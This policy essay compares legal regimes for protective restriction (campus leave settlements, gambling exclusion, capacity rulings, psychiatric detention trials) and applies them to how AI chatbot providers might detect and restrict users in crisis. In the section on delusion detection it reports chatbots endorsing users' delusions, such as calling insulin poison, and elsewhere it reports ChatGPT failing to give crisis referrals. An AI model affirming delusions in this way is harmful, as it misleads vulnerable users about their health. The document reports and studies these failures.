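The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bars employers, public bodies and many private businesses, including private universities, from excluding people because of a disability. Serious depression can count as a disability. The law makes an exception for a person who poses a "direct threat", but the regulation for public bodies, eCFR's *Direct threat* (2010), covers only threats "to the health or safety of others". The definition for private universities has the same limit.

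Congress chose this wording partly because it distrusted protection as a reason to exclude people. The law journal article *ADA Integration Mandate and Suicidal Students* (2022) quotes Senator Ted Kennedy, who explained during the 1990 debates that an employer could not refuse to hire someone with HIV to protect that person from infections at work. He said that risk was for the applicant to consider with his doctor. Congress also listed "overprotective rules and policies" among the forms of discrimination that disabled people face.

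The regulation for public universities did not define "direct threat" until a new rule took effect in 2011. The Justice Department explained in *Direct Threat* (2010) that it was matching the definition for private businesses. The National Association of College and University Attorneys (NACUA) objected in *New Title II Regulations Regarding Direct Threat* (2012) that it saw no good reason to treat threats to oneself differently from threats to others, since a university is trying to prevent serious harm in both cases. The harm may be equally serious, but a student who endangers only herself has not imposed the risk on anyone else. NACUA's argument is stronger when the student is too ill to make a real choice.

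Employment law gives people less protection against being excluded for their own safety. Mario Echazabal had liver damage, and the oil company Chevron refused him a refinery job because its doctors thought the chemicals there would worsen the damage. In 2002, the US Supreme Court upheld a regulation that lets employers consider a threat to the worker himself, provided they assess him individually. As of 2022, no court had decided whether a private university could use the same argument against a suicidal student.

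Before the 2011 rule, the US Education Department's civil rights office let universities remove students who endangered themselves, but it checked how they did so. NACUA describes three cases:

- Bluffton University removed a student with bipolar disorder after a suicide attempt, without contacting her clinicians or reading her records. A week later, her counsellor said she was no longer suicidal and had encouraged her to resume her studies. The office found that Bluffton had broken the law.
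- Guilford College removed a student who had repeatedly cut herself. The office ruled against the college too, partly because it hadn't considered anything milder.
- Woodbury University barred a student from her dormitory over the Christmas break, after she had harmed herself at Thanksgiving. The office accepted this.

Woodbury had restricted one place for a few weeks, because it had reason to think she would be in danger there.

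*Helping Students at Risk of Self-Harm* (McDonough, 2019) reports that the civil rights office still allows involuntary leave as a last resort. Before forcing a student to leave, a university must consider adjustments that would let the student stay, and must encourage voluntary leave. The office also objects to fixed minimum absences and to policies that treat self-harm only as a disciplinary matter.

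#### The Stanford and Yale settlements

In 2018, students sued Stanford University, alleging that it barred students in crisis from campus without assessing them individually and pressured them to take leave that it called voluntary. Stanford settled without admitting fault. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019), the university may impose leave for a student's own safety only if there is a significant risk and no reasonable accommodation would reduce that risk enough. An accommodation might be a lighter course load, a different room or more time for assignments.

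The dean must tell the student in writing why he is considering leave and let her respond. He must also consult the disability office and give significant weight to the opinions of the people treating her. An administrator who has no part in the decision answers her questions about the process. If the dean imposes leave, she has a week to appeal to a more senior official, who can consider new information and whether the decision was reasonable.

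In an emergency, Stanford can bar a student from campus before the assessment is finished. The dean must then send the written notice as quickly as possible and try to decide within a week, as long as the student answers requests for information promptly.

Yale University settled a similar lawsuit in 2023. One plaintiff was Elis for Rachael, a group of alumni, students and relatives formed after a first-year student, Rachael Shaw-Rosenbaum, died by suicide. The policy attached to the *Joint Motion for Approval of Individual Settlement and for Continuing Jurisdiction* (2023) has nearly the same test as Stanford's, and adds that a diagnosis or a particular treatment is never enough by itself to justify leave. A senior university clinician assesses the student, and a dean decides. The student has seven days to appeal in writing to another dean, and must stay on leave during the appeal.

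Yale lets students on leave keep more access than Stanford does. They can usually visit campus, use their email for three years and hold a campus job, and those already on Yale's fuller health plan can buy coverage for another year. Stanford generally lets a student on involuntary leave keep her email, but bars her from campus and from university jobs unless the dean agrees otherwise. Yale also began offering part-time study to some students with urgent medical needs, according to the *Elis for Rachael v. Yale University Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* (2023) from the Bazelon Center, which represented the plaintiffs.

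An AI provider could similarly restrict only part of a service. If it thought a companion character was harming a user, it could remove the character but let the user keep his saved work and access to a plain assistant.

Returning from a mental health leave is sometimes harder for students than staying enrolled would have been. Yale must strongly consider the treating clinician's view and explain any refusal in writing, and students can reapply as often as they like. Stanford generally makes students wait at least a full quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the civil rights office's objection to minimum absences. The Justice Department reached an agreement with Brown University after finding that Brown had kept out students who were ready to return from mental health leave.

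Both settlements let the university decide appeals, with no outside review of individual cases. But Stanford had to tell the plaintiffs' lawyers twice a year how many students it had considered for leave, placed on leave and readmitted. Yale publishes yearly figures on leave and return. An AI provider could publish similar figures on suspensions without identifying anyone.

Involuntary leave can discourage students from seeking help. In a lawsuit against Harvard, plaintiffs allege that one student avoided campus treatment for suicidal thoughts because she feared it would affect her enrolment, according to The Harvard Crimson. Harvard asked a judge to dismiss the case in October 2025, and the plaintiffs then filed a more detailed complaint.

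Universities also fear lawsuits for doing too little. In a 2018 case against the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the state's highest court held that a university may have to take reasonable steps if it knows that a student has recently attempted suicide or has stated plans to do so. Suicidal thoughts alone do not create this duty. McDonough lists the court's examples of reasonable steps, none of which removes the student from the university: starting a suicide prevention protocol, telling an emergency contact, and calling emergency services if necessary.

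American courts disagree about whether disability law covers a business that exists only online, so it is uncertain whether a suspended chatbot user could bring a claim like the Stanford students'.

### Gambling

Gambling law often starts with a restriction the gambler asks for. In Great Britain, a free national scheme called GAMSTOP lets people bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. They can't cancel early, and when the chosen period ends, the block continues for years unless they ask the scheme to lift it. This is a Ulysses contract of the kind Feinberg defended, though much stricter than the midnight chatbot lock discussed earlier. Such strictness is easier to defend for gambling than for chatbots, because someone who can't place a bet at one in the morning loses very little, but a chatbot may be a person's only company.

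GAMSTOP covers every licensed site because a gambler shut out by one company could otherwise join another within minutes. Chatbot users can switch just as easily, but a shared register of people who have mentioned suicide would spread very sensitive health information among companies.

British operators must also act when a customer hasn't asked for help. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, part of the licence rules for online gambling, requires companies to watch for signs of harm from the day an account opens. The signs they must consider include spending, time spent gambling, changes in behaviour and what the customer tells them. Their response must fit the number and strength of the signs. They may go straight to strong action if the case needs it, and must end the relationship with the customer "where necessary".

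If the signs are strong, the company must stop sending the customer marketing and offering him new bonuses, even if it leaves his account open. Similarly, for the woman who uses a companion chatbot for five hours every evening, the provider could turn off messages that invite her back. This would restrict the provider more than it restricts her, so it needs much less justification than a time limit.

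The rule also requires operators to act automatically on strong signs of harm, so that customers don't have to wait for an employee to notice. An employee must then review how the process worked in each customer's case, and the customer must be able to contest any automated decision that affects him. The operator must also check whether each intervention changed his behaviour. In one enforcement case, the Commission found that an operator's only automatic controls to prevent harm in real time were financial limits. The operator also hadn't evaluated its contacts with customers, so it couldn't tell whether they needed more help.

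This rule is a useful model for AI providers, but it does little to protect customers from mistakes. The company decides which signs count as strong, and the rule sets no standard of proof and no maximum length for a restriction. Companies must check that they contact at least as many customers as published rates of problem gambling would suggest, but they don't have to check how many they restrict unnecessarily. A regulator that copied the rule for chatbots would push companies to intervene more often without requiring them to find out how many users they had misjudged.

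In Singapore, a spouse, parent, child or sibling can apply to bar someone from casinos because his gambling is harming the family. A panel appointed by the National Council on Problem Gambling decides, and the gambler can give his side. The law also automatically excludes some groups, including undischarged bankrupts, whether or not a particular member gambles too much.

A family can see unpaid bills and missing savings that a casino can't, so its evidence is valuable. But relatives also have their own interests, so an independent panel should hear both sides. The case for family exclusion is weaker for chatbots. Gambling can lose the whole household's rent money, whereas a wife who dislikes her husband's AI companion may just want him to live differently. Excluding him at her request would be even worse if he had been using the chatbot to talk about being afraid of her.

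### Internet use

The Court of Protection makes decisions for adults in England and Wales who lack the capacity to make them. In February 2019, Mr Justice Cobb ruled on two people whose use of social media worried their carers. A was a young man with a learning disability who had sent intimate pictures of himself to strangers and looked for extreme pornography. *Mental capacity for social media and the internet* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2019) describes B as a woman in her thirties with a learning disability and epilepsy who needed support to stay safe when communicating with others. She had sent personal details and intimate photographs to men she didn't know.

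In the judgment quoted in Mental Health Law Online's *Re A*, Cobb treated capacity to use social media as separate from capacity to decide about other kinds of contact. Someone might be unable to judge strangers online but able to choose which friends to see. Cobb also stressed how important the internet is to disabled people, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, social media and the internet* links to his use of the UN disability convention.

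He then listed what a person needs to understand, retain and weigh:

- other people may pass on what you share, and you may not know or be able to stop them;
- privacy settings can sometimes limit this;
- rude or offensive material may upset people;
- people you meet online may lie about who they are;
- some of them may exploit or harm you;
- looking at or sharing some extreme material may be a crime.

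These are basic facts, and a person doesn't need to know how the privacy settings work. Cobb deliberately left out the risk that internet use is addictive or psychologically harmful. Many people with capacity never think about that risk, or don't care about it, so he thought it unfair to require a disabled person to understand it. On this approach, the woman with the AI companion wouldn't lack capacity merely because she had never considered that it might be habit-forming.

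The judge, Cobb, found that A lacked capacity to use social media. A kept some access under a care plan with restrictions intended to keep him safe. B also lacked capacity at the time, but Cobb made only an interim decision because she might gain it with help. Garden Court Chambers' *Re A*, a summary by barristers, notes that Cobb wanted carers to try such help before asking the court for a final ruling. Later in 2019, the Court of Appeal accepted his list as guidance that judges should adapt to each case.

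Some newspapers made the decisions sound much broader than they were. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains court cases to the public, criticised a *Times* headline saying that social workers could stop vulnerable people using social media. The court can make a decision for an adult only if the adult lacks the capacity to make it, and many vulnerable people have that capacity.

A similar list for chatbots might include the facts that a chatbot isn't a person, can be confidently wrong, and may agree with a mistaken user. A provider could explain these facts to a confused user and ask him to put them in his own words. This would be closer to the English duty to help people decide than suspending him would be.

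### The four compared

| | Who decides | Threshold | How long | Review | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guns** (US states) | A judge, usually at the request of police or relatives | Danger of injury with a gun; often clear and convincing evidence for a full order | Days or weeks at first, then often up to a year | Full hearing, and a court decision on any renewal | Everything except guns and, in some states, a gun licence |
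| **Campuses** (Stanford, Yale) | A dean, advised by clinicians or disability staff | Significant risk that no reasonable accommodation can reduce enough | Set individually, until the university clears a return | Internal appeal within a week | Usually email; at Yale, also campus visits and jobs |
| **Gambling** (Britain, Singapore) | The gambler, the company, or a panel at a family's request | The gambler's own request, signs of harm, or harm to the family | Six months to five years or more under GAMSTOP; no set limit for company action | Staff check automated decisions and customers can contest them; in Singapore, a panel hears the gambler | Everything except the gambling covered by the exclusion |
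| **Internet** (England and Wales) | A judge | Lack of capacity for this decision, and a restriction in the person's best interests | While the person lacks capacity and the restriction remains in their interests | The court can reconsider, and carers should try to help the person gain capacity | In A's case, restricted access |

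## How well dangerous moments can be predicted

A judge who takes away a man's pistol, or a dean who sends a student home, relies on a forecast that the person would otherwise come to harm. Researchers have tried for decades to forecast suicide, with poor results. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies, spanning fifty years, that followed people over time to find out what predicts suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths. No category of risk factor predicted these outcomes much better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the fifty years. Few studies had looked at several risk factors together, so the researchers recommended algorithms that could combine many of them.

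Existing algorithms for predicting suicide are fairly good at ranking people by risk but much worse at identifying who will die. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models covering more than 14 million people in five countries. Most of the models had a positive predictive value for suicide of 1% or less, meaning that at most one in 100 people they flagged died by suicide.

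Suicide is hard to predict mainly because it is rare. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. The algorithms flagged 45% of the people who later died by suicide and 5% of those who didn't. In the groups studied, about 7 people in 1,000 died by suicide in a year. An algorithm would flag about three of those seven and about 50 of the other 993, so only 6% of the people it flagged would die by suicide. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, the figure would be around 0.1%.

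Older questionnaires do about as well. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, by Carter, Milner and colleagues, found a pooled positive predictive value of 5.5% for suicide. Some studies of algorithms report far better results. In *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a review that also covers suicidal thoughts, values averaged 41% and ranged from 2% to 100%. Spittal and colleagues explain how a study's design can produce such high numbers. Researchers often compare people who harmed themselves with a similar number who didn't, which makes self-harm look far more common than it is and alarms far more reliable.

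Clinicians don't predict much better. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' judgments scored 0.67 for predicting attempts within a month and 0.60 within six months. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A high risk score still carries some information. According to *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths. Yet only 5.4% of the patients with those scores attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide. A hospital could reasonably offer all of them extra help, but it couldn't know that any particular patient was about to die.

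Commitment law makes prediction harder because it concerns harm in the next few days or weeks. Fewer people harm themselves in a short period than in a long one, so more of the alarms are false. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. A chatbot provider has evidence that hospital records lack, because it can see what a user is writing now. That might improve a short-term forecast, but someone would have to find out what users did afterwards to show that it does.

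### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

In practice, providers mostly look for signs of a crisis in what users have already written, which is easier than predicting what they will do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of sign among people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

- about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent;
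- about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania;
- about 0.15% show signs of a potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Some users fall into more than one group. To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched real traffic for matching conversations. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially.

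The company also acknowledged that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. It didn't publish its system's error rates, so it is hard to know how far off the estimates are. If the system wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand, those mistakes would add about 0.1 percentage points to each estimate.

These small percentages represent a lot of people. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* quotes journalist Casey Newton's calculation that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users at the time was 560,000 people. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users. If the percentages had stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week would be showing signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 would be showing signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026)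 calls such cases rare but doesn't update the percentages.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, show signs of suicidal planning. A detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A human reviewer then reads every flagged conversation, confirms 90% of the true alarms and clears 95% of the false ones.

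| | Users showing signs | Other users | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Kept by the reviewer | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

The detector wrongly flags only one in a hundred users who show no signs, but there are so many such users that 88% of its alarms are false. If the provider suspended everyone the detector flagged, it would suspend about seven people by mistake for each one it meant to suspend. With only 12% of alarms correct, an alarm does not meet even the ordinary civil standard of proof, "more likely than not".

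Human review helps a great deal, but it also misses some real cases. The detector misses 150 of the 1,500 users and the reviewer wrongly clears another 135, so 19% of them get no response. With a billion users, reviewers would also have to read about 11 million alarms a week, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up.

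The 71% holds only if the detector and the reviewer make their mistakes independently. They probably don't, because both read the same words. If a novelist pasted in a character's suicide note without explanation, it could fool either of them. If the reviewer cleared only 70% of the false alarms, about 3,000 would remain, and 29% of the final alarms would be right.

The result is just as sensitive to the detector's false alarm rate. Most people use a general chatbot for things like homework, code or recipes, which a good detector should rarely mistake for a crisis. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other users instead of 1%, 57% of its alarms would be correct before anyone reviewed them. For psychosis and mania, which are rarer, the original detector would do worse, with only about 6% of its alarms correct.

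This calculation counts an alarm as right if the user showed signs of suicidal planning, whether or not he would have gone on to attempt suicide or die. If the 1,215 users whom the reviewer kept had the same risk as the high-scoring outpatients, about 66 would attempt suicide within 90 days and about three would die. People who write about a plan may well be in more danger than those patients, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell.

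### How well software and clinicians read chat logs

Detectors often do well in tests, but most of their alarms can still be false when suicidal texts are rarer than in the test. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), a filter caught 96.7% of the texts that involved suicide and correctly passed 97.8% of the others. About one in seven of the test texts involved suicide, and 87.5% of the filter's suicide alarms were right. With the same error rates but OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, only about 6% of the alarms would be right.

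*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used to check the conversations had flagged those six and five others, so six of its 11 flags were correct.

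Six cases are too few to show that the checker rarely misses anything. The researchers' confidence interval for the share of cases it catches runs from 54% to 100%. Signs of risk were also several times as common in these conversations as OpenAI estimates they are among ChatGPT's weekly users. At OpenAI's rate, about 15% of the checker's alarms would be correct, close to the figure for the hypothetical detector in the table.

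Ash also has a simpler classifier that runs during conversations. Across the full 20,000, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that it had missed, though the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages.

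Clinicians who reviewed flagged conversations for Stamatis and colleagues agreed with each other on 97% of them, but reviewers find delusions harder to judge. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. Three raters labelled samples of the messages, and the researchers compared a language model's labels with the raters' most common answer. The model caught 80% of the user messages that endorsed a delusion, but a third of the messages it flagged did not endorse one.

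The raters themselves agreed only moderately about users' messages, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The task was hard partly because they had to decide whether someone believed an implausible idea or was joking, speculating or telling a story. If trained people disagree about whether a message is delusional, a provider can't be confident that its software is right, and a user has good reason to want a chance to explain what he meant.

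Both the raters and the model did somewhat better with the chatbots' messages. Agreement among the raters rose to 0.60, and three-quarters of the model's flags were correct. The chatbots also endorsed delusions more often than the users did, in 29% of their messages compared with 15%. A provider could therefore start by checking its own chatbot's replies. If the chatbot has told a man that his insulin is poison, the provider can correct that claim without first deciding whether he is psychotic.

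**Dependence.** Overreliance on a chatbot is even harder to detect from a chat log. OpenAI looks for signs of an exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company can see that the woman with the AI companion talks to it for five hours every evening, but unless she mentions her friends, it doesn't know whether she has stopped seeing them. OpenAI hasn't published how often its system gets this right, but it reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians also rated chatbots' replies, in simulated conversations about suicide. Agreement about what a chatbot should say doesn't show that clinicians can tell which users are dependent or in danger.

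**Languages.** Detectors can fail badly outside English. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models on calls in Levantine Arabic, and several labelled all or nearly all of the calls as at risk. Such a model misses almost nobody, but its alarms can't help a provider decide whom to restrict. Translating the calls into English could preserve performance, though the researchers want this tested on other data. OpenAI doesn't break down its estimates by language, age or ethnicity, so they don't show whether its system wrongly flags some groups more often than others. A provider that knows only its average error rate could restrict speakers of one language far too often without noticing.

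### Detecting risk that builds up over time

OpenAI's 2026 update describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use for a limited time if there is a serious safety concern. In the company's own tests of difficult suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, its default model gave safe responses 39% more often with these notes. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT misread the user's later conversations too.

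Waiting for a pattern should reduce false alarms, but it can also miss someone's first clear statement. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents of teenagers. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered alerts. ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

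Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that 450 test prompts led ChatGPT to send only two alerts to parents. Not every prompt called for an alert, so the other 448 were not all missed emergencies. OpenAI said that most of the tests might have ended before the alerts were active, because linking a parent's account can take hours. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), the testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert.

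### How many false alarms are acceptable

How accurate an alarm must be depends on what measure the provider takes in response. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is right, *B* the benefit of the measure to a user who is in danger, and *H* its harm to a user who isn't. The measure does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, if *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*).

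A banner with a crisis line briefly irritates a user who was wrongly flagged. If that harm is a fiftieth of the benefit to someone in danger, the banner is worth showing even if only 2% of alarms are correct. The detector in the table easily meets this standard without a human reviewer. Switching the user to a more careful model probably requires somewhat better evidence, because a wrongly flagged novelist or nurse may get less useful answers.

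A wrongly flagged user whose account is closed can lose his saved work and perhaps the only place where he talks about his problems. If this harm is as large as the benefit to someone in danger, more than half of the alarms must be right for closures to do more good than harm. The detector alone falls far short of that. The 71% reached with a reviewer would be enough, but only if the two stages err independently. If the harm is three times the benefit, more than 75% of the alarms must be right, and even the reviewed alarms miss that threshold.

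Spittal and colleagues describe a similar calculation for medical care. In this simulation, contacting high-risk patients and following up with them was cost-effective even if the test used to choose them identified only 17% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of other people. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, was cost-effective only if the test identified at least 36% of real cases. But tests this weak would miss most of the people who could have benefited.

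Spittal and colleagues therefore advise hospitals not to use risk scores to decide who gets help after self-harm. They recommend assessing every such patient's needs and providing effective follow-up care. A provider could similarly make the chatbot's replies safer in every conversation that mentions suicide, without trying to predict which users will attempt it.

If closing an account makes a suicidal user more likely to attempt suicide, *B* is negative, and the provider would be wrong to close the account even if every alarm were correct.

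## Trials and natural experiments on compulsion

A protective restriction is worth imposing only if it leaves the person better off, and simple comparisons are a poor way to tell whether it does. Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026) reports that patients who began treatment against their will were doing less well five years later. Compulsion may have harmed them, but they may also have been more ill from the start. Studies of suicide have the same problem. According to *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure*, past psychiatric hospitalisation is the strongest known risk factor for suicide, but hospitals admit many patients because they already seem suicidal. An AI provider that compared suspended users with everyone else would probably find more suicide attempts among the suspended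 users, even if the suspensions had helped them.

Researchers can avoid this problem when people receive different treatments by chance. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups should be alike in other respects. In a natural experiment, people end up in different groups through some accident of circumstance. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a trial that randomly assigned suicidal people to detention, so the best evidence on detention comes from natural experiments.

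### Detention in borderline cases

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an emergency doctor can have someone detained in a psychiatric hospital for up to five days. The next free doctor takes the most urgent case, so which doctor a patient sees is largely a matter of luck. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses this chance assignment to study 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. The doctors detained 78% of patients overall, but a doctor near the reluctant end of the range detained 64%, and one near the other end detained 93%.

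Suppose two such doctors each saw the same 100 patients. Both would detain the 64 clearest cases and release the seven mildest. Only the second would detain the other 29. In reality the doctors see different patients, but chance decides who sees whom, so the two groups should be similar on average. If the second doctor's patients do worse, the likely reason is that he detained those 29. The comparison can't show what detention does for the 64, because neither doctor would release them. The researchers estimate that, across the full range of doctors, 43% of patients were borderline cases like the 29.

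For these borderline patients, detention seems to have done harm. It raised their risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to about 2.1%, and their risk of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%. Detained patients also earned $1,128 less in the following quarter, and more of them moved into homeless shelters. Detention did not noticeably increase their use of outpatient care or medication. The harm from losing a job or a home may therefore have outweighed any benefit of the hospital stay.

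In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer doubts that patients reach doctors at random and that doctors affect later outcomes only through the decision to detain. A doctor who readily detains people might, for instance, also do less to arrange help for those he releases. Emanuel and colleagues checked the first assumption and found that a doctor's readiness to detain was unrelated to his patients' recorded characteristics. On the second, they point out that other doctors treat the patients once they are on the ward. These checks are reassuring but can't exclude every difference between doctors. In the example of the two doctors, an extra risk of death of one percentage point for 29 patients in 100 comes to about three more deaths per 1,000 patients seen, so a fairly small bias could matter.

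The county also detains an unusually large share of the people its doctors evaluate. In 2012, a man with a history of involuntary hospitalisation shot nine people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, killing two, and the researchers think this made doctors more cautious. Where doctors detain fewer people, borderline patients are probably sicker and might benefit from detention. Welle, who works for the county, told MindSite News that it would be tragic if readers concluded that the county should abolish detention (*In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*, 2025). He thinks it should detain fewer borderline patients.

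Records of 196,610 emergency and urgent-care visits by American veterans suggest that a hospital stay might help people who have just attempted suicide. All of the veterans had suicidal thoughts or had recently attempted suicide, and about 12% made an attempt in the following year, whether or not the hospital admitted them. Among those who had made an attempt within the past day, however, the risk was 7 to 10 percentage points lower for patients who were admitted. For those with suicidal thoughts alone, admission mostly made no difference. Admission was not randomly assigned, and the figures don't separate patients who were detained from those who agreed to stay. Still, most users flagged by a chatbot provider would resemble the veterans with suicidal thoughts alone, because the provider usually knows only that they have written about suicide.

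In Norway, the areas that used compulsion most did so two and a half times as often as those that used it least, after allowing for age, sex and how urban the area was. Nyttingnes (2024), in *Catchment area rates of involuntary care and subsequent patient morbidity and mortality*, followed 21,481 patients and found no significant sign that those in low-compulsion areas died sooner or spent more time in hospital, and no significant relationship between compulsion and suicide rates. This is a conference abstract, and the study may have missed a real but small effect, but its results do not support the fear that using less compulsion leads to many more deaths.

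None of these studies measured how suspension affects chatbot users, who rarely lose a job or a home along with their account. The Allegheny result is still relevant to how much evidence a provider should require before suspending someone, because accepting weaker evidence adds only borderline cases. Even if suspension helped users in obvious danger, that would not show that it helps borderline users.

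### Supervised treatment in the community

A *community treatment order* is much like the American outpatient orders described earlier, and often begins when a patient leaves hospital. In England and Wales, which introduced these orders in 2008, doctors can recall the patient to hospital for up to 72 hours but can't give medication by force at home. The orders are meant for people who repeatedly stop treatment, relapse and return to hospital.

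*Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)* (Burns, Rugkåsa et al., 2013) tested whether the orders break this cycle. The researchers randomly assigned patients who were about to leave hospital either to an order or to an older form of leave, under which detained patients go home for a short trial period. The median time under compulsion in the community was 183 days for patients assigned to an order and eight days for those assigned to leave. Patients in both groups typically saw staff about twice a month.

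After a year, 59 of the 166 patients on orders and 60 of the 167 on leave had gone back to hospital, or 36% of each group. The groups' symptoms and everyday functioning did not differ either. The confidence interval runs from a 25% lower risk of readmission with orders to a 33% higher one, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

About a quarter of the patients didn't get what they were randomly assigned, mostly because doctors remained free to change their minds. Leaving these patients out didn't change the result. Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, raised the more serious objection that the trial enrolled the wrong patients and that its psychiatrists were unlikely to use their powers assertively.

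His first point has some force. Patients had to be well enough to consent, and 91 of the 442 assessed for the trial refused to take part. People who refuse a trial may also refuse treatment, and an order is supposed to help those people most. His second point is weaker. *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years* (Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues, 2016) reports that psychiatrists recalled 40% of the 198 patients studied to hospital. *Community treatment orders still don’t work at 36 months*, from the National Elf Service, reports that a longer follow-up of the trial also found no benefit.

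Studies without random assignment have had more mixed results. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* summarises a 2018 analysis of 41 studies, which found no consistent evidence that compulsory community treatment reduces readmissions or shortens hospital stays. In New South Wales, *Factors influencing the outcomes of Community Treatment Orders* compared 5,506 people on orders with 9,761 similar patients who were not. Overall, the two groups were about equally likely to return to hospital, and those on orders spent more days there. But among patients with non-affective psychosis, a category that includes schizophrenia, the odds of readmission were a third lower for those on orders. This is hard to reconcile with OCTET, in which about 85% of patients had schizophrenia. The orders may have helped the Australian patients, or doctors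 may have selected patients who were already likely to do better.

For a chatbot provider, the nearest equivalent to compulsory community treatment is a condition on access, such as a compulsory weekly check-in. In OCTET, both groups received similar care but one was under compulsion for longer, and the extra compulsion made no measurable difference. If check-ins help chatbot users, a provider should find out whether offering them works as well as requiring them.

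### Plans made in advance

A *joint crisis plan* records what a patient wants to happen in a future psychiatric emergency. The patient negotiates it with the clinical team while well enough to do so. Unlike the Ulysses contracts discussed earlier, it need not bind the patient. It can just list which treatments have helped before and whom to call.

In an early English trial with encouraging results, Henderson, Flood and colleagues randomly assigned 160 people with psychosis or bipolar disorder to have a joint crisis plan or not (*Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*). Over the next 15 months, hospitals compulsorily admitted or treated 13% of those with a plan and 27% of those without one.

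*Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports a later and much larger trial, known as CRIMSON, with 569 people and 64 community teams. This time the plans made little difference. Doctors detained 18% of patients with plans and 20% of the others. Patients with plans reported somewhat better relationships with their clinicians.

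Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, studied 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille who had a serious mental illness and had been in hospital involuntarily within the past year. Half could write an advance directive with the help of a *peer worker*, someone who has been through mental illness and is trained and paid to support others. Within a year, 27% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. The group offered peer workers' help also reported fewer symptoms and felt more in control of their lives.

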